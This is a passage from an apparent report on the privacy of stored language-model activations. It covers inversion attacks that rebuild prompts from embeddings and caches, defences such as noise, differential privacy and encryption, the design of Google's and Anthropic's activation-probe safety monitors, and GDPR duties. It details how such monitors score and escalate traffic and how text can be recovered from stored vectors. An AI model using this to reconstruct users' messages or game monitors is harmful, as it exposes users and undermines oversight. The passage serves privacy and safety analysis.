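Studies of another attack, ZSinvert, disagree. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) reports that it remains effective with noise up to 0.01, while Wang and colleagues measured a BLEU score of about 1. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues let the attacker use the encoder without noise, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed only noisy answers. The studies also had different aims, since ZSinvert tries to recover meaning more than wording. A company that adds noise to its own database has the clean encoder, so it is in the stronger position, that of the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study.

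Newer defences choose the direction of the noise. *TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) trains a system to add noise at right angles to the embedding. The system kept BLEU below 3, while classifiers using the protected embeddings were still right at least 70% of the time on four collections. Ordinary noise achieved a worse balance. But if a company can still use a classifier to identify the subject of a message, so can anyone else who has the embedding. Even if this method hid the wording of the lithium question, the embedding could still reveal that it mentions psychiatric medicine.

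Search depends on each stored vector staying close to the original embedding of its text, so noise that keeps search working can't move the vector far. A company that kept the original messages could embed them again and match them to the noisy vectors. The EDPB cautions that it is hard to tell when inaccuracies are large enough to prevent this kind of linking, since "noisy data may leak information in unexpected ways".

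### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns added randomness into a mathematical guarantee. A method M that randomises its output is ε-differentially private if, for any two inputs a and b and any set S of possible outputs:

P(M(a) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(b) ∈ S)

If a and b are the activations of two different messages, a small ε means that both messages would produce any given stored vector with nearly the same probability, so it is hard to tell from the vector which one the user wrote. A common method is to limit how much the vectors can differ and then add random noise from a Laplace distribution, using more noise for a smaller ε.

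Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a record comes from the lithium question rather than from one particular alternative. Seeing the record can raise those odds to at most 2.7 to 1,000 if ε = 1, but up to about 3,300 to 1 if ε = 15. At ε = 15, the person could therefore become nearly certain without the guarantee being broken.

Dong and colleagues tested Laplace noise and three simpler defences on mental-health prompts, using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. They attacked each defence with a T5 model they had trained, which doesn't need Llama's weights. They measured usefulness by how well Llama could still answer multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

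| Defence | Strength | Llama's answers | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantising the model | 8 or 4 bits | Slightly worse at 4 bits | Almost unaffected |
| Dropout, which sets random entries to zero | 70% of entries or more | Close to guessing | Similarity in meaning still above 70 out of 100 |
| Noise in the input vectors | σ = 0.01 | Below 40% | Almost unaffected |
| Noise in the input vectors | σ = 0.05 or 0.1 | At the level of guessing | Defeated |
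| Laplace noise | ε = 5,000 | Slightly worse | Equally effective |

An ε of 5,000 gives no practical privacy guarantee, because the bound it sets is e^5,000, a number with more than 2,000 digits. The noise did stop Token Basis Selection, the attack that searches with the model's weights, at every setting tested. A company that tested only that attack would have wrongly concluded that its activations were safe.

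These tests require noisy activations to remain more useful than stored activations need to be. Dong and colleagues consider activations that another server needs to finish the computation, so the later layers must still work with the noisy values. An operator that stores activations for one classifier could add more noise, as long as the classifier still worked.

*DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) tested nine defences for a similar arrangement, in which the user's device disguises the prompt before sending it to a server. The attacker imitates the defence on other texts to get training examples, then continues training on the stolen vectors without knowing the original texts. A large store of protected vectors therefore helps the attacker.

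The next table shows results for medical questions with Llama3-8B. Usefulness is the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers, scored from 0 to 100. Sensitive tokens include medical terms, names and numbers.

| Defence | Usefulness | Tokens recovered (%) | Sensitive tokens recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| DPNR, ε = 15 | 73 | 95.3 | 95.4 |
| Santext, ε = 3 | 54 | 71.1 | 69.0 |
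| DP-Forward, ε = 15 | 2 | 8.4 | 15.1 |

Santext replaces tokens with similar ones at random. DPNR masks some tokens and adds Laplace noise, according to *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026). DPNR and DP-Forward have the same ε in the table but very different results, because DPNR limits each entry separately and DP-Forward limits the whole vector. A company that wants to show its records are anonymous therefore has to state more than ε. It also has to state which inputs the guarantee makes hard to tell apart and how it limited the vectors.

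The results were better for simple tasks. Some differentially private methods limited recovery and still let a model judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. Strong noise may be practical if a company needs only one broad judgement about each message. The company could also store the judgement and delete the vector.

### Rounding the numbers

Quantisation saves space by storing each number with fewer bits. Seputis and colleagues rounded embeddings to 8 bits by dividing each entry by the largest one, multiplying by 127 and rounding to a whole number. Search quality hardly changed on any of the five collections, but vec2text did much worse. Its BLEU score fell from 59 to 19 on a collection of arguments, but only from 36 to 27 on short questions from Quora, which are the most like the lithium question.

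Vec2text had not been trained on rounded embeddings in this test. Seputis and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew about the rounding could train on rounded examples or try to restore the lost detail.

For activations, someone with the model can more easily round each candidate's activation in the same way and look for a match with the stored record, because rounding always gives the same result for the same number. This fails only if two candidates round to the same vector, as some whole prompts did in von Strauss's 4-bit test.

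SipIt recovered every prompt from the compressed Llama-3.1-8B and from a compressed Mistral-7B, taking less than two minutes per prompt on Mistral. Nikolaou and colleagues had quantised both models' weights to 4 bits, but not the stored vectors. An attacker who runs the same 4-bit model gets matching activations, so these results show that compressing a model doesn't protect its users' prompts. They don't show how well SipIt works when the stored vectors are themselves rounded, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave inversion under noise and quantisation to future work.

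Dropout has a similar weakness. If an operator set 80% of a 4,096-entry activation to zero, the remaining 819 or so entries could hold roughly 13,000 bits, while identifying a token takes about 17. An attacker with the model could ignore the zeros and compare the rest.

### Averages and selected features

Averaging a message's activations into one vector blocks SipIt, which needs a separate activation for each token. The average also no longer shows which part of the message caused a warning. But many embeddings are averages of this kind, and attackers can often recover short texts from them, so averaging is a weak defence for the 12-token lithium question. It probably protects the exact wording of a long conversation much better, but not necessarily its subject.

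A company could instead keep only a few features for each message. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, so a million messages would average nearly 1,000 per combination. Nobody could rebuild a sentence from ten bits, and even a company that still had the chats often couldn't tell which message a record came from. This protection disappears if records from the same person share a user code, because ten messages together then provide up to 100 bits.

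### Secret transformations and encryption

Some defences disguise vectors with a secret that only the user or operator knows. In the simplest version, the operator multiplies every activation x by a secret matrix K and stores xK. Anyone with K can reverse this. So can someone who has the model and enough known messages with their disguised activations, because they can compute x for each token and work out K from 4,096 sufficiently varied pairs of x and xK. Each token gives one pair, so about 340 messages of 12 tokens could be enough.

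More complex schemes combine several ways of obscuring the data. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) reports that adding noise to the embeddings did not stop attackers from recovering tokens. Secret matrices made the activations very hard to exploit, but attackers could still use the attention scores until the defence also shuffled the attention heads and blocks.

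Good test results for a defence can quickly become outdated, as they did for ObfusLM. This 2025 defence secretly reorders the vocabulary and mixes the vectors of similar tokens. On film reviews, the best earlier attack recovered 26.2% of the tokens, but a newer attack by Huang and colleagues recovered 73.5%. From a disguised medical case, they recovered the patient's age and the antidepressant fluoxetine, but got her temperature and some of her symptoms wrong.

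Standard encryption is much stronger against someone without the key, but search systems and probes normally can't use the vectors until someone decrypts them. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but Dong and colleagues consider current versions far too slow for language models and suggest running the whole model inside protected hardware instead. The stored files need protection too, since the caches that Luo and colleagues attacked were outside such hardware.

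The EDPB accepts that encryption can support anonymisation by limiting access, but stresses that encryption is meant to be reversible. Encrypted activations therefore remain personal data for a company that has the key and can identify the users, and for any cloud host that stores them as the company's processor. They are probably anonymous for a thief without the key, unless the thief could realistically get the key or break the encryption.

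If the company destroyed every copy of the key and deleted any unencrypted copies of the data, nobody could read it and the result would be close to deletion.

### Removing account numbers

Removing account numbers causes few problems if nobody needs to act on individual accounts, but it leaves the vectors unchanged, so inversion attacks work as well as before. The EDPB lists data without direct identifiers as a simple case of personal data if the remaining details clearly identify people.

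Replacing account numbers with codes can be even weaker protection. Suppose a company runs each eight-digit account number through a public hash function, which turns it into a fixed string of characters. There are only 100 million possible numbers, so an ordinary computer could quickly hash them all and match every code to its account number. A random code can't be reversed this way, but it still links all of one user's records.

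### Which measures could change a record's status

If a company keeps both the accounts and the chats, no single measure makes the stored data anonymous unless it removes so much information that each record fits many different chats. For example, the company could reduce each message to yes-or-no labels for five broad topics and delete the vector, account number and time. That leaves 32 possible combinations, so a million messages would average about 31,000 per combination. The company would also have to merge or delete rare combinations, since one that occurred only once could point to a single chat. The remaining data would probably be anonymous even to the company, but useful only for statistics.

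An outside recipient has less information than the company, so more measures could make the activations anonymous to it. Encrypted activations could be anonymous to a laboratory that has no realistic way to get the key, but the laboratory couldn't study them. Strong noise or averages of long conversations might be enough if the laboratory also had no account data or user codes. The company would have to test each defence with attacks designed for it, including attacks on the shortest and most unusual messages.

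A contract that forbids inversion would add some protection. The EDPB says such measures should be reliable, verifiable and enforceable. A company could hardly verify compliance if the laboratory had its own copy of the file, because an inversion run on the laboratory's computers would leave no trace elsewhere. The company could check much more if researchers had to work on its servers, where it could record what they ran.

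The EDPB also recommends safety margins, because attacks improve and people may gain access to more information. In September 2025, Seputis and colleagues found noise of 0.01 effective against vec2text, but less than a year later DAEI recovered much of the text at the same noise level. A company that keeps a protected file to itself can respond to such a result by adding noise or deleting the file. It can't do this for copies that others have downloaded, so a published file needs a much larger margin from the start.

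## What do activation-based safety monitors need to store?

A monitor can stop a harmful reply without storing the activations it reads. The model computes them anyway, a probe turns them into a score, and the operator can then discard them. Operators have other reasons to keep records, such as checking past decisions, training better probes and finding misuse spread over many conversations. For most of these purposes, the text or the score is more useful than the activations.

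### Google's monitor for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed a monitor that Google runs in its Gemini products. They tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, both alone and in a two-stage system that works as follows:

1. Gemini processes the prompt and computes its activations as usual.
2. The probe reads every token's activation at one layer, halfway through the model, and produces a score for the prompt.
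3. If the score is below a lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless. If it is above an upper threshold, the system treats the prompt as an attack.
4. If the score is between the two, the system sends the text to a language model, which decides.

A probe that averages over the whole prompt works badly on long prompts, because one harmful request barely changes the average of several hundred thousand tokens. In the tests, it missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 3%. It computes a weighted average over every run of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest one it finds:

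average = (α₁v₁ + … + α₁₀v₁₀) / (α₁ + … + α₁₀)

Here v measures how strongly a token suggests an attack, and α is the weight the probe gives that token. The probe runs 10 parallel versions of this calculation, called heads, so it must store α and v for the last 10 tokens in each head, or 200 numbers, plus the highest averages so far. It can discard each activation as soon as it has computed α and v. In a model like Llama-3 8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

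The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Its error rate was 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.0%, on a measure that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Together they made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The paper gives two figures for the share of prompts that went to Flash at the most accurate setting, 8% and about 3%.

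Developing a probe takes more storage than running one. Kramár and colleagues saved the activations of their training and test prompts to disk so they could try many probe designs without running Gemini again. Some of these prompts came from real users, and Google had removed personal details from them.

Some of the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If Gemini's activations were the size of Llama-3 8B's, one layer's activations for one such prompt would fill about 7.4 GB. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the team looked for designs that could learn from short prompts alone. The paper doesn't describe what the deployed monitor keeps.

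### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic tested a similar idea in 2025 on its Claude 3 Sonnet family. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that a probe could match a separate classifier that uses about 2% as much compute as the main model.

A later version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe it, the probe reads activations from the model as it processes the prompt and writes the reply. One token can produce a misleadingly high score, so the system uses a running average:

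mₜ = a·zₜ + (1 − a)·mₜ₋₁

Here zₜ is the probe's score at token t, and a determines how much the newest score counts. The system has to keep only one number, m, from one token to the next. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, assesses the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's.

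In a month-long trial on real traffic from 1 December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. An operator that stored every exchange the probe escalated would keep about 110 times as many as one that stored only those the full system flagged. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% to computation.

The second classifier and a human reviewer would both work from the conversation itself, so neither needs the probe's activations. Monitors built on SAEs don't need to store features either. For example, Rakuten's system, which uses SAE features to find personal details in messages, could discard the features once it has labelled each token.

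### Four storage designs

An operator can discard everything after scoring, keep the score, keep activations for flagged exchanges, or keep activations or feature logs for all traffic. The table compares these designs for a million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, assuming the operator doesn't keep the text. The figures are for one layer of a model the size of Llama-3 8B, with 50 features per token and Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05%.

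| What the operator keeps | Size | Can it check a past decision? | Can it retrain the probe? | Can it search for a new harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing after scoring | None | No | No | No |
| One score per exchange | 2 MB | Only whether the score passed the threshold | No | No |
| Activations for flagged exchanges | 4.1 GB | Yes, if it flagged the exchange | Partly | Only among flagged exchanges |
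| Feature logs for all traffic | 300 GB | Partly | Yes, for a probe that reads features | Yes, if the features capture the harm |
| Activations for all traffic | 8.2 TB | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Retraining also requires labels identifying which exchanges were harmful. People can't label activations by looking at them, so an operator without the text would need labels made at the time of the exchange, or would have to reconstruct what the user wrote.

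**Score and discard** leaves nothing for a thief to take or an employee to read. The operator can still block replies and count how many it blocks. But if a user appeals, the operator has no record to check, and the user would have to send the message again.

A more serious objection is that some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it isn't enough, because sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks in different sessions and accounts. This is a good reason to keep some record, but it doesn't have to contain activations. Anthropic's solution is to keep prompts and outputs for a limited time.

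**Keeping the score** lets an operator see which accounts repeatedly set off the monitor. The operator can also test a new threshold by counting how many past exchanges would have exceeded it, but can't tell from the scores how many of those were harmful. In an appeal, a score of 0.97 confirms that the exchange set off the monitor but doesn't show whether the monitor was right.

An operator might want to keep the score at every token, to show which part of a conversation caused the alarm. This would take only 2 KB per exchange but could reveal much more than a single score. Someone with the model and the probe could try likely words at each position and keep those that reproduce the stored score, much as SipIt does with activations. A 2-byte score may often be precise enough to tell the likely words apart. Rounding each score to "low", "medium" or "high" would make the words much harder to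 recover.

**Keeping activations for flagged exchanges** lets the operator see where the probe reacted, run an improved probe on the same cases, and use the false alarms as harmless examples in training. But these records contain no attacks that the monitor missed, so the operator can't use them to tell whether a probe with fewer false alarms also misses more attacks.

Storage exposes the people whom the monitor flagged, rightly or wrongly. In the earlier example of a misuse probe, most of the flagged messages were harmless. If the operator already keeps the text of flagged exchanges, storing the activations adds little exposure but also little benefit.

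**Keeping records for all traffic** is the only one of these designs that lets an operator search past traffic for a harm nobody was looking for at the time. If investigators discover a new type of fraud in March, the operator could train a probe on examples of it and run the probe on February's activations.

The calculation would take little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, whereas running even a 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion. Searching feature logs would also be quick, but it might miss a harm that the SAE's dictionary doesn't represent well.

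The ability to search for new harms also creates the main privacy risk. The operator, a company that later buys it, or a thief who also has the model could train a probe to detect mental illness or political opinions and run it on the same archive. A user who asked about lithium couldn't have known what probes someone might run years later.

### Recomputing activations from stored text

An operator that has the text and the same model version can usually recompute the activations. The text of the million exchanges in the table would take up about 4 GB, roughly a two-thousandth of the space one layer's activations would need.

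Developers disagree about whether it is more practical to store activations or recompute them when training probes. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic recompute them, because moving activations out of the processors' fast memory takes much longer than computing them again. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing them, and attribute the difference to their probes reading one layer while Anthropic's read many. Both teams chose for speed and cost, and either could use the other method.

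To recompute the activations, the operator needs the model's full input, including hidden instructions, earlier messages and any documents or search results. The software can feed the saved reply back into the model instead of generating a new one, so the randomness in how models choose words doesn't matter. Saving the token IDs as well avoids errors, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way.

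An operator cannot recompute activations after deleting every copy of the text, so it might want to keep the activations to audit the monitor later. But this would undo much of the benefit of deleting the text, since inversion attacks could probably reconstruct it from the activations.

It also fails if the operator no longer has the model. An operator that withdraws a model from service can avoid this by archiving the weights and the software. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, as much as one layer's activations for about 2,000 of the exchanges in the table. An outside auditor of a closed model has no such archive and depends on the provider.

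Old activations are also of limited use after the operator upgrades the model. A probe trained on one model's activations generally won't work on those of a differently trained model, so the operator needs new activations to train a new probe. It can get these by running stored text through the new model, but can't derive them from the old activations.

Finally, the recomputed numbers may differ slightly from the originals. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. With rounding to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different processors, or the same processor handling a different number of requests at once, may add the same numbers in a different order.

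Such differences rarely matter to a probe, but they can change a decision when the score is very close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, a score of 0.9001 might become 0.8999. An operator that has to prove the outcome of a monitoring check should therefore save the original score, the threshold and the versions of the model and probe. This takes a few bytes, whereas saving the activations would take megabytes.

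### What providers say they keep

The table shows what Anthropic's published terms say about its commercial services.

| Record | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Key-value caches | In memory for the cache's lifetime, then promptly deleted |
| Prompts and outputs on the API, most models | Not kept by default, though some features require storage |
| Prompts and outputs, Covered Models | 30 days |
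| Flagged prompts and outputs | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Activations and feature logs | Not mentioned |

Under a zero data retention contract, a provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and responses after replying. Anthropic allows prompt caching under these contracts and states that it doesn't store the prompts, although it holds key-value caches and cryptographic hashes in memory. Attackers can recover text from such caches, so the prompts are protected mainly by the caches' short lifetime and by keeping outsiders from accessing the memory.

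Even under a zero-retention contract, Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a chat. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's help page, the company also kept safety classifier results for zero-retention customers. The current API terms don't mention classifier results. The seven-year limit on scores is in Anthropic's general commercial terms.

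Covered Models are Anthropic's most capable ones, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The 30-day rule took effect on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company needs to compare many requests to detect campaigns such as espionage or data extortion. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in some cases, such as after an automated flag, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

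Many businesses objected to the rule, especially those in regulated industries. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which still requires the monitoring data to be stored but lets eligible customers keep it in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send warnings to the customer, whose staff can review them.

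OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. Its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers assess each interaction separately, so they can't detect risks that emerge only over several, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the new system sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

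Customers who use it with zero retention must provide storage they control, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. OpenAI can also exclude a customer from zero retention for particular models, and then it keeps the content in encrypted logs. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

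Anthropic's terms for its API, Covered Models and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards don't mention activations, so customers can't tell from them whether the company keeps any after scoring. OpenAI's zero-retention promise refers to prompts and model responses. A provider could argue that stored activations are neither, so a customer who wants to rule out their storage would need a contract that names activations.

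### Published activation datasets

Researchers also publish activations so that others can train and compare monitors without running the model. Microsoft's TaskTracker, for example, supports research on detecting when text that a model reads, such as an email, diverts it from the user's task. Dong and colleagues' study of how to rebuild prompts links to TaskTracker's code for handling activations.

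The privacy risk of such a dataset depends mostly on the source texts. If the texts are safe to publish, a researcher can release them with the name of an open model so that others can compute the activations themselves. A full set of activations from an open model is usually too private to publish if the source texts are.

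## What duties follow when monitoring logs are personal data?

A company may store monitoring logs that are personal data, but it has to justify keeping them and respond to requests from the people they concern. Under the GDPR these duties fall mainly on the controller, which for a consumer chat service is normally the company that runs it. No CJEU judgment deals with activation logs, so applying the rules to them means reasoning from cases about other records.

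### A legal basis for monitoring

Article 6 of the GDPR requires a controller to have at least one of six legal bases for each use of personal data. For safety monitoring, the most likely basis is legitimate interests. In its opinion on AI models, the EDPB divides the test for this basis into three steps.

The first step is to identify an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real. The EDPB's examples include detecting fraudulent behaviour and improving threat detection in an information system, so blocking requests for help with cyberattacks should qualify. Keeping activations for some unspecified future use is too speculative.

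The second step, necessity, requires that storing the data serve the interest and that no less intrusive method achieve the same purpose just as effectively. Stored activations often fail this test. The company can use a probe to block a reply and then discard the activations, and a reviewer who hears an appeal needs the text. To justify storing the activations, the company would have to name a task for which the text and the probe's score are not enough.

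In the third step, the company weighs its interest against those of its users. The EDPB considers how sensitive the data is, how many people it covers, what could happen to them, and what they reasonably expect. Users of a chat service may well expect checks for misuse, but they are less likely to expect an archive that someone can search for signs of illness. The EDPB warns that a notice in a privacy policy doesn't by itself mean users expect their data to be used that way. It also warns that mass data collection for training can make people feel watched and censor themselves. An archive of everyone's chats could have the same effect.

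Extra safeguards can help a company pass the third step, but only if they go beyond what the law already requires. For training data, the EDPB suggests an unconditional opt-out, among other safeguards. That wouldn't work for misuse monitoring, because attackers would opt out, but a company could let users opt out of research use of their logs. Under Article 21, users can also object for reasons specific to their situation. The company must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue or needs the data for legal claims.

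The EDPB took a similar view in its September 2025 draft guidelines on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on platforms and other online intermediaries. According to DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, the EDPB named legitimate interests as the most appropriate legal basis for voluntary efforts to find and remove illegal content. EDRi (2025) supported this but asked for a reminder that platforms must still test whether each measure is necessary and proportionate. The DSA doesn't cover every chatbot, so the draft is only an analogy for many chatbot providers.

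A company can rely on a legal obligation instead if EU or member state law requires the processing. RPC's *EDPB clarifies interplay between the Digital Services Act and the GDPR* reports that some DSA duties, such as those on protecting minors, may qualify in limited circumstances. A duty under US law, such as the duty to report apparent child sexual abuse material, doesn't qualify on its own.

A newer EU duty comes closer to requiring monitoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. The regulation mentions abuse detection as one possible safeguard, so an image generator's provider has a better argument than a text chatbot's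 provider that it is legally obliged to monitor. But the regulation doesn't require anyone to store activations, and providers are expected to follow data-protection law when they track misuse.

A company must also carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Mondaq's *Layered approach needed for compliance* reports that the EDPB thinks voluntary detection on platforms may require an assessment, because it can involve systematic monitoring and automated decisions. A probe that runs on every message probably requires one too. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a report for the EDPB, offers a method for identifying the risks of language-model systems. A company can use this method as part of its assessment, but not as a replacement for it.

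### Reusing the log for research or training

Article 5 requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible, including its link to the original purpose, the sensitivity of the data, and the consequences for the people concerned.

Using flagged exchanges to reduce a misuse probe's false alarms is close to the original purpose and probably compatible with it. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, is further from that purpose, but Article 5 treats scientific research as compatible if the researchers apply suitable safeguards. These include removing names or replacing them with codes, and using anonymous data if it would serve the research equally well. Koriagin and colleagues trained their SAEs on public web pages, so a company would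 have to explain why its study needed private chats.

Training a commercial model on the log is the hardest reuse to defend. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter from a course on AI and data protection, gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a customer-support model on past conversations. It would need the customers' consent or another valid basis for the new purpose. The EDPB considers whether the data improves the service only for the user who supplied it or changes it for everyone. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU doubted that "product improvement" could justify Facebook's large-scale collection of data about its users' activity elsewhere.

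The log's purpose has to be specific, so a company can't avoid the problem by giving it a broad one such as "safety and research" from the start. It would do better to keep a separate, smaller research set with its own justification and deletion date.

### When a feature is labelled with an illness

Article 9 prohibits processing special category data, such as health data, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, legal claims, information the person has manifestly made public, and reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law. Legitimate interests is not an exception.

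Three CJEU judgments show how little it takes for data to fall under Article 9:

- In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian law required the publication of officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names. The Court held that this was special category data because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation.
- In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court held that linking a user's visits to certain websites with their account can fall under Article 9. It doesn't matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set.
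- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon. The Court held that the order details were health data even though customers might have been buying for someone else. A certain probability that the medicine was for the customer was enough.

The lithium question is a stronger case of health data than a pharmacy order, because the user writes "I am taking lithium". A log entry that links the account to a feature labelled "psychiatric medication" is therefore almost certainly health data. Deleting the label would change little if the company kept the feature number and the list of descriptions, because it could look the label up again.

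It is less clear whether Article 9 covers activations that nobody has labelled. They can reveal the illness to anyone with the model, and under the *Meta* rule a single message that reveals an illness could bring a whole mixed archive under the prohibition. Taken literally, that rule would also cover almost any large store of emails or chats. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court avoided a similar result for search engines by applying the prohibition only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice means when someone asks them to remove a link. A chat provider could argue for the same treatment, but the argument is much weaker if the provider chooses to sort its users' messages by health condition.

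Consent is an awkward solution because a user can agree to have their own health data stored, but can't agree on behalf of a brother they mention in a question.

The amended AI Act adds a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias. A company could use it to check whether its misuse probe wrongly flags people who mention a mental illness, if synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't work. The company would have to restrict access to the data, share it with nobody and delete it after correcting the bias. The exception doesn't cover misuse monitoring. White reports that the Council's position on the GDPR reform would allow sensitive data in AI training under new safeguards, but a log for catching misuse is not obviously training data.

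Article 10 restricts the processing of data about criminal convictions and offences. It is unsettled whether this covers a company's own automated score marking someone as a likely cyberattacker, and many requests that break a provider's rules are not crimes.

### Suspending an account because of a score

Suppose the misuse probe gives a message a score of 0.97 and software suspends the account. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human review and contest the decision.

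The leading case is *SCHUFA* (2023), which concerned a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA told her the score but not how it had weighed the information behind it. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank would make the decision without knowing how the score worked, and the agency that did know would have no duty to explain it.

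Article 22 could apply to an outside company that sells misuse scores if chat providers suspend accounts largely because of those scores. A company that runs both the probe and the accounts can't avoid the rule by treating the score and the suspension as separate steps.

The effect must also be significant. Losing an account that a person needs for work could qualify, but losing a free account for an hour probably wouldn't. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts and found that Uber hadn't shown its human review was more than symbolic. Blocking a single reply will rarely be significant enough, so a provider can usually automate blocking and have a person decide on account suspensions.

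In the earlier example, only 8% of flagged messages were real requests for help with a cyberattack. A company that suspended accounts automatically would act on about 11 harmless messages for every real request. A reviewer could correct most of these errors by reading the messages, but not from the scores alone, so a company that stores only scores lacks the information it needs to suspend accounts reliably.

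The EDPB's draft guidelines on the DSA advise platforms that search for illegal content to protect accuracy and avoid automated decisions with legal effects, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025). BCLP's *The EU Digital Services Act through a GDPR lens* adds that platforms that process reports of illegal content automatically must meet the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR and tell users about the automation. The EDPB (2025) stresses that users keep their GDPR rights even when the DSA provides for suspending their accounts.

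### Answering an access request

Under Article 15, people can ask for a copy of their data and for an explanation of why the company holds it, who receives it and how long it will be kept. In a 2023 case about an Austrian credit agency, the CJEU held that the copy must be faithful and intelligible. One layer's activations for the lithium question are 49,152 decimals, and a file of them would be faithful but not intelligible.

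A useful reply would include the message, if the company still has it, along with the date, the score, the threshold, what the probe is meant to detect and whether the score led to any action. For a feature log, the company would list the active features' descriptions and warn that the descriptions may be wrong. It could offer the raw numbers as a separate file.

If the company has deleted the text but kept the activations and the model, it could probably reconstruct the message. No court has decided whether the duty to provide an intelligible copy requires it to do so. Refusing would be awkward, because the company would be telling the user that the record is unreadable after keeping it to interpret with its own tools.

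People affected by an automated decision can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused a woman a contract because of her credit score. The Court held that a complex formula isn't an adequate explanation, and that the company must describe which data it used and how. So sending a suspended user the probe's 4,096 weights wouldn't be enough. If the company believes a fuller answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the user can see.

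### Erasing every copy

People can ask a company to erase their data under Article 17 when, for example, the company no longer needs the data or had no right to hold it. But the company can keep evidence it needs for a legal claim, so someone who misused the service can't always have the record erased.

When the right to erasure applies, the company has to find and delete the chat, the embedding, any stored key-value cache, the activations, the feature log, the scores and the copies in research sets. It must also tell anyone who received the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This is manageable if every derived record carries the ID of its source message, but very difficult if the company began tracking copies only after the first request arrived.

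The company can keep a probe trained on the message if the probe's weights reveal nothing about any individual. If they might, the company can retrain the probe without the message, since retraining a small classifier takes little compute, unlike retraining a language model.

A company might prefer to anonymise a log instead of deleting it. The EDPB points out that if the original remains, making an anonymous copy doesn't contribute to storage limitation, the duty to keep personal data no longer than necessary.

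### Records that the holder can't match to a person

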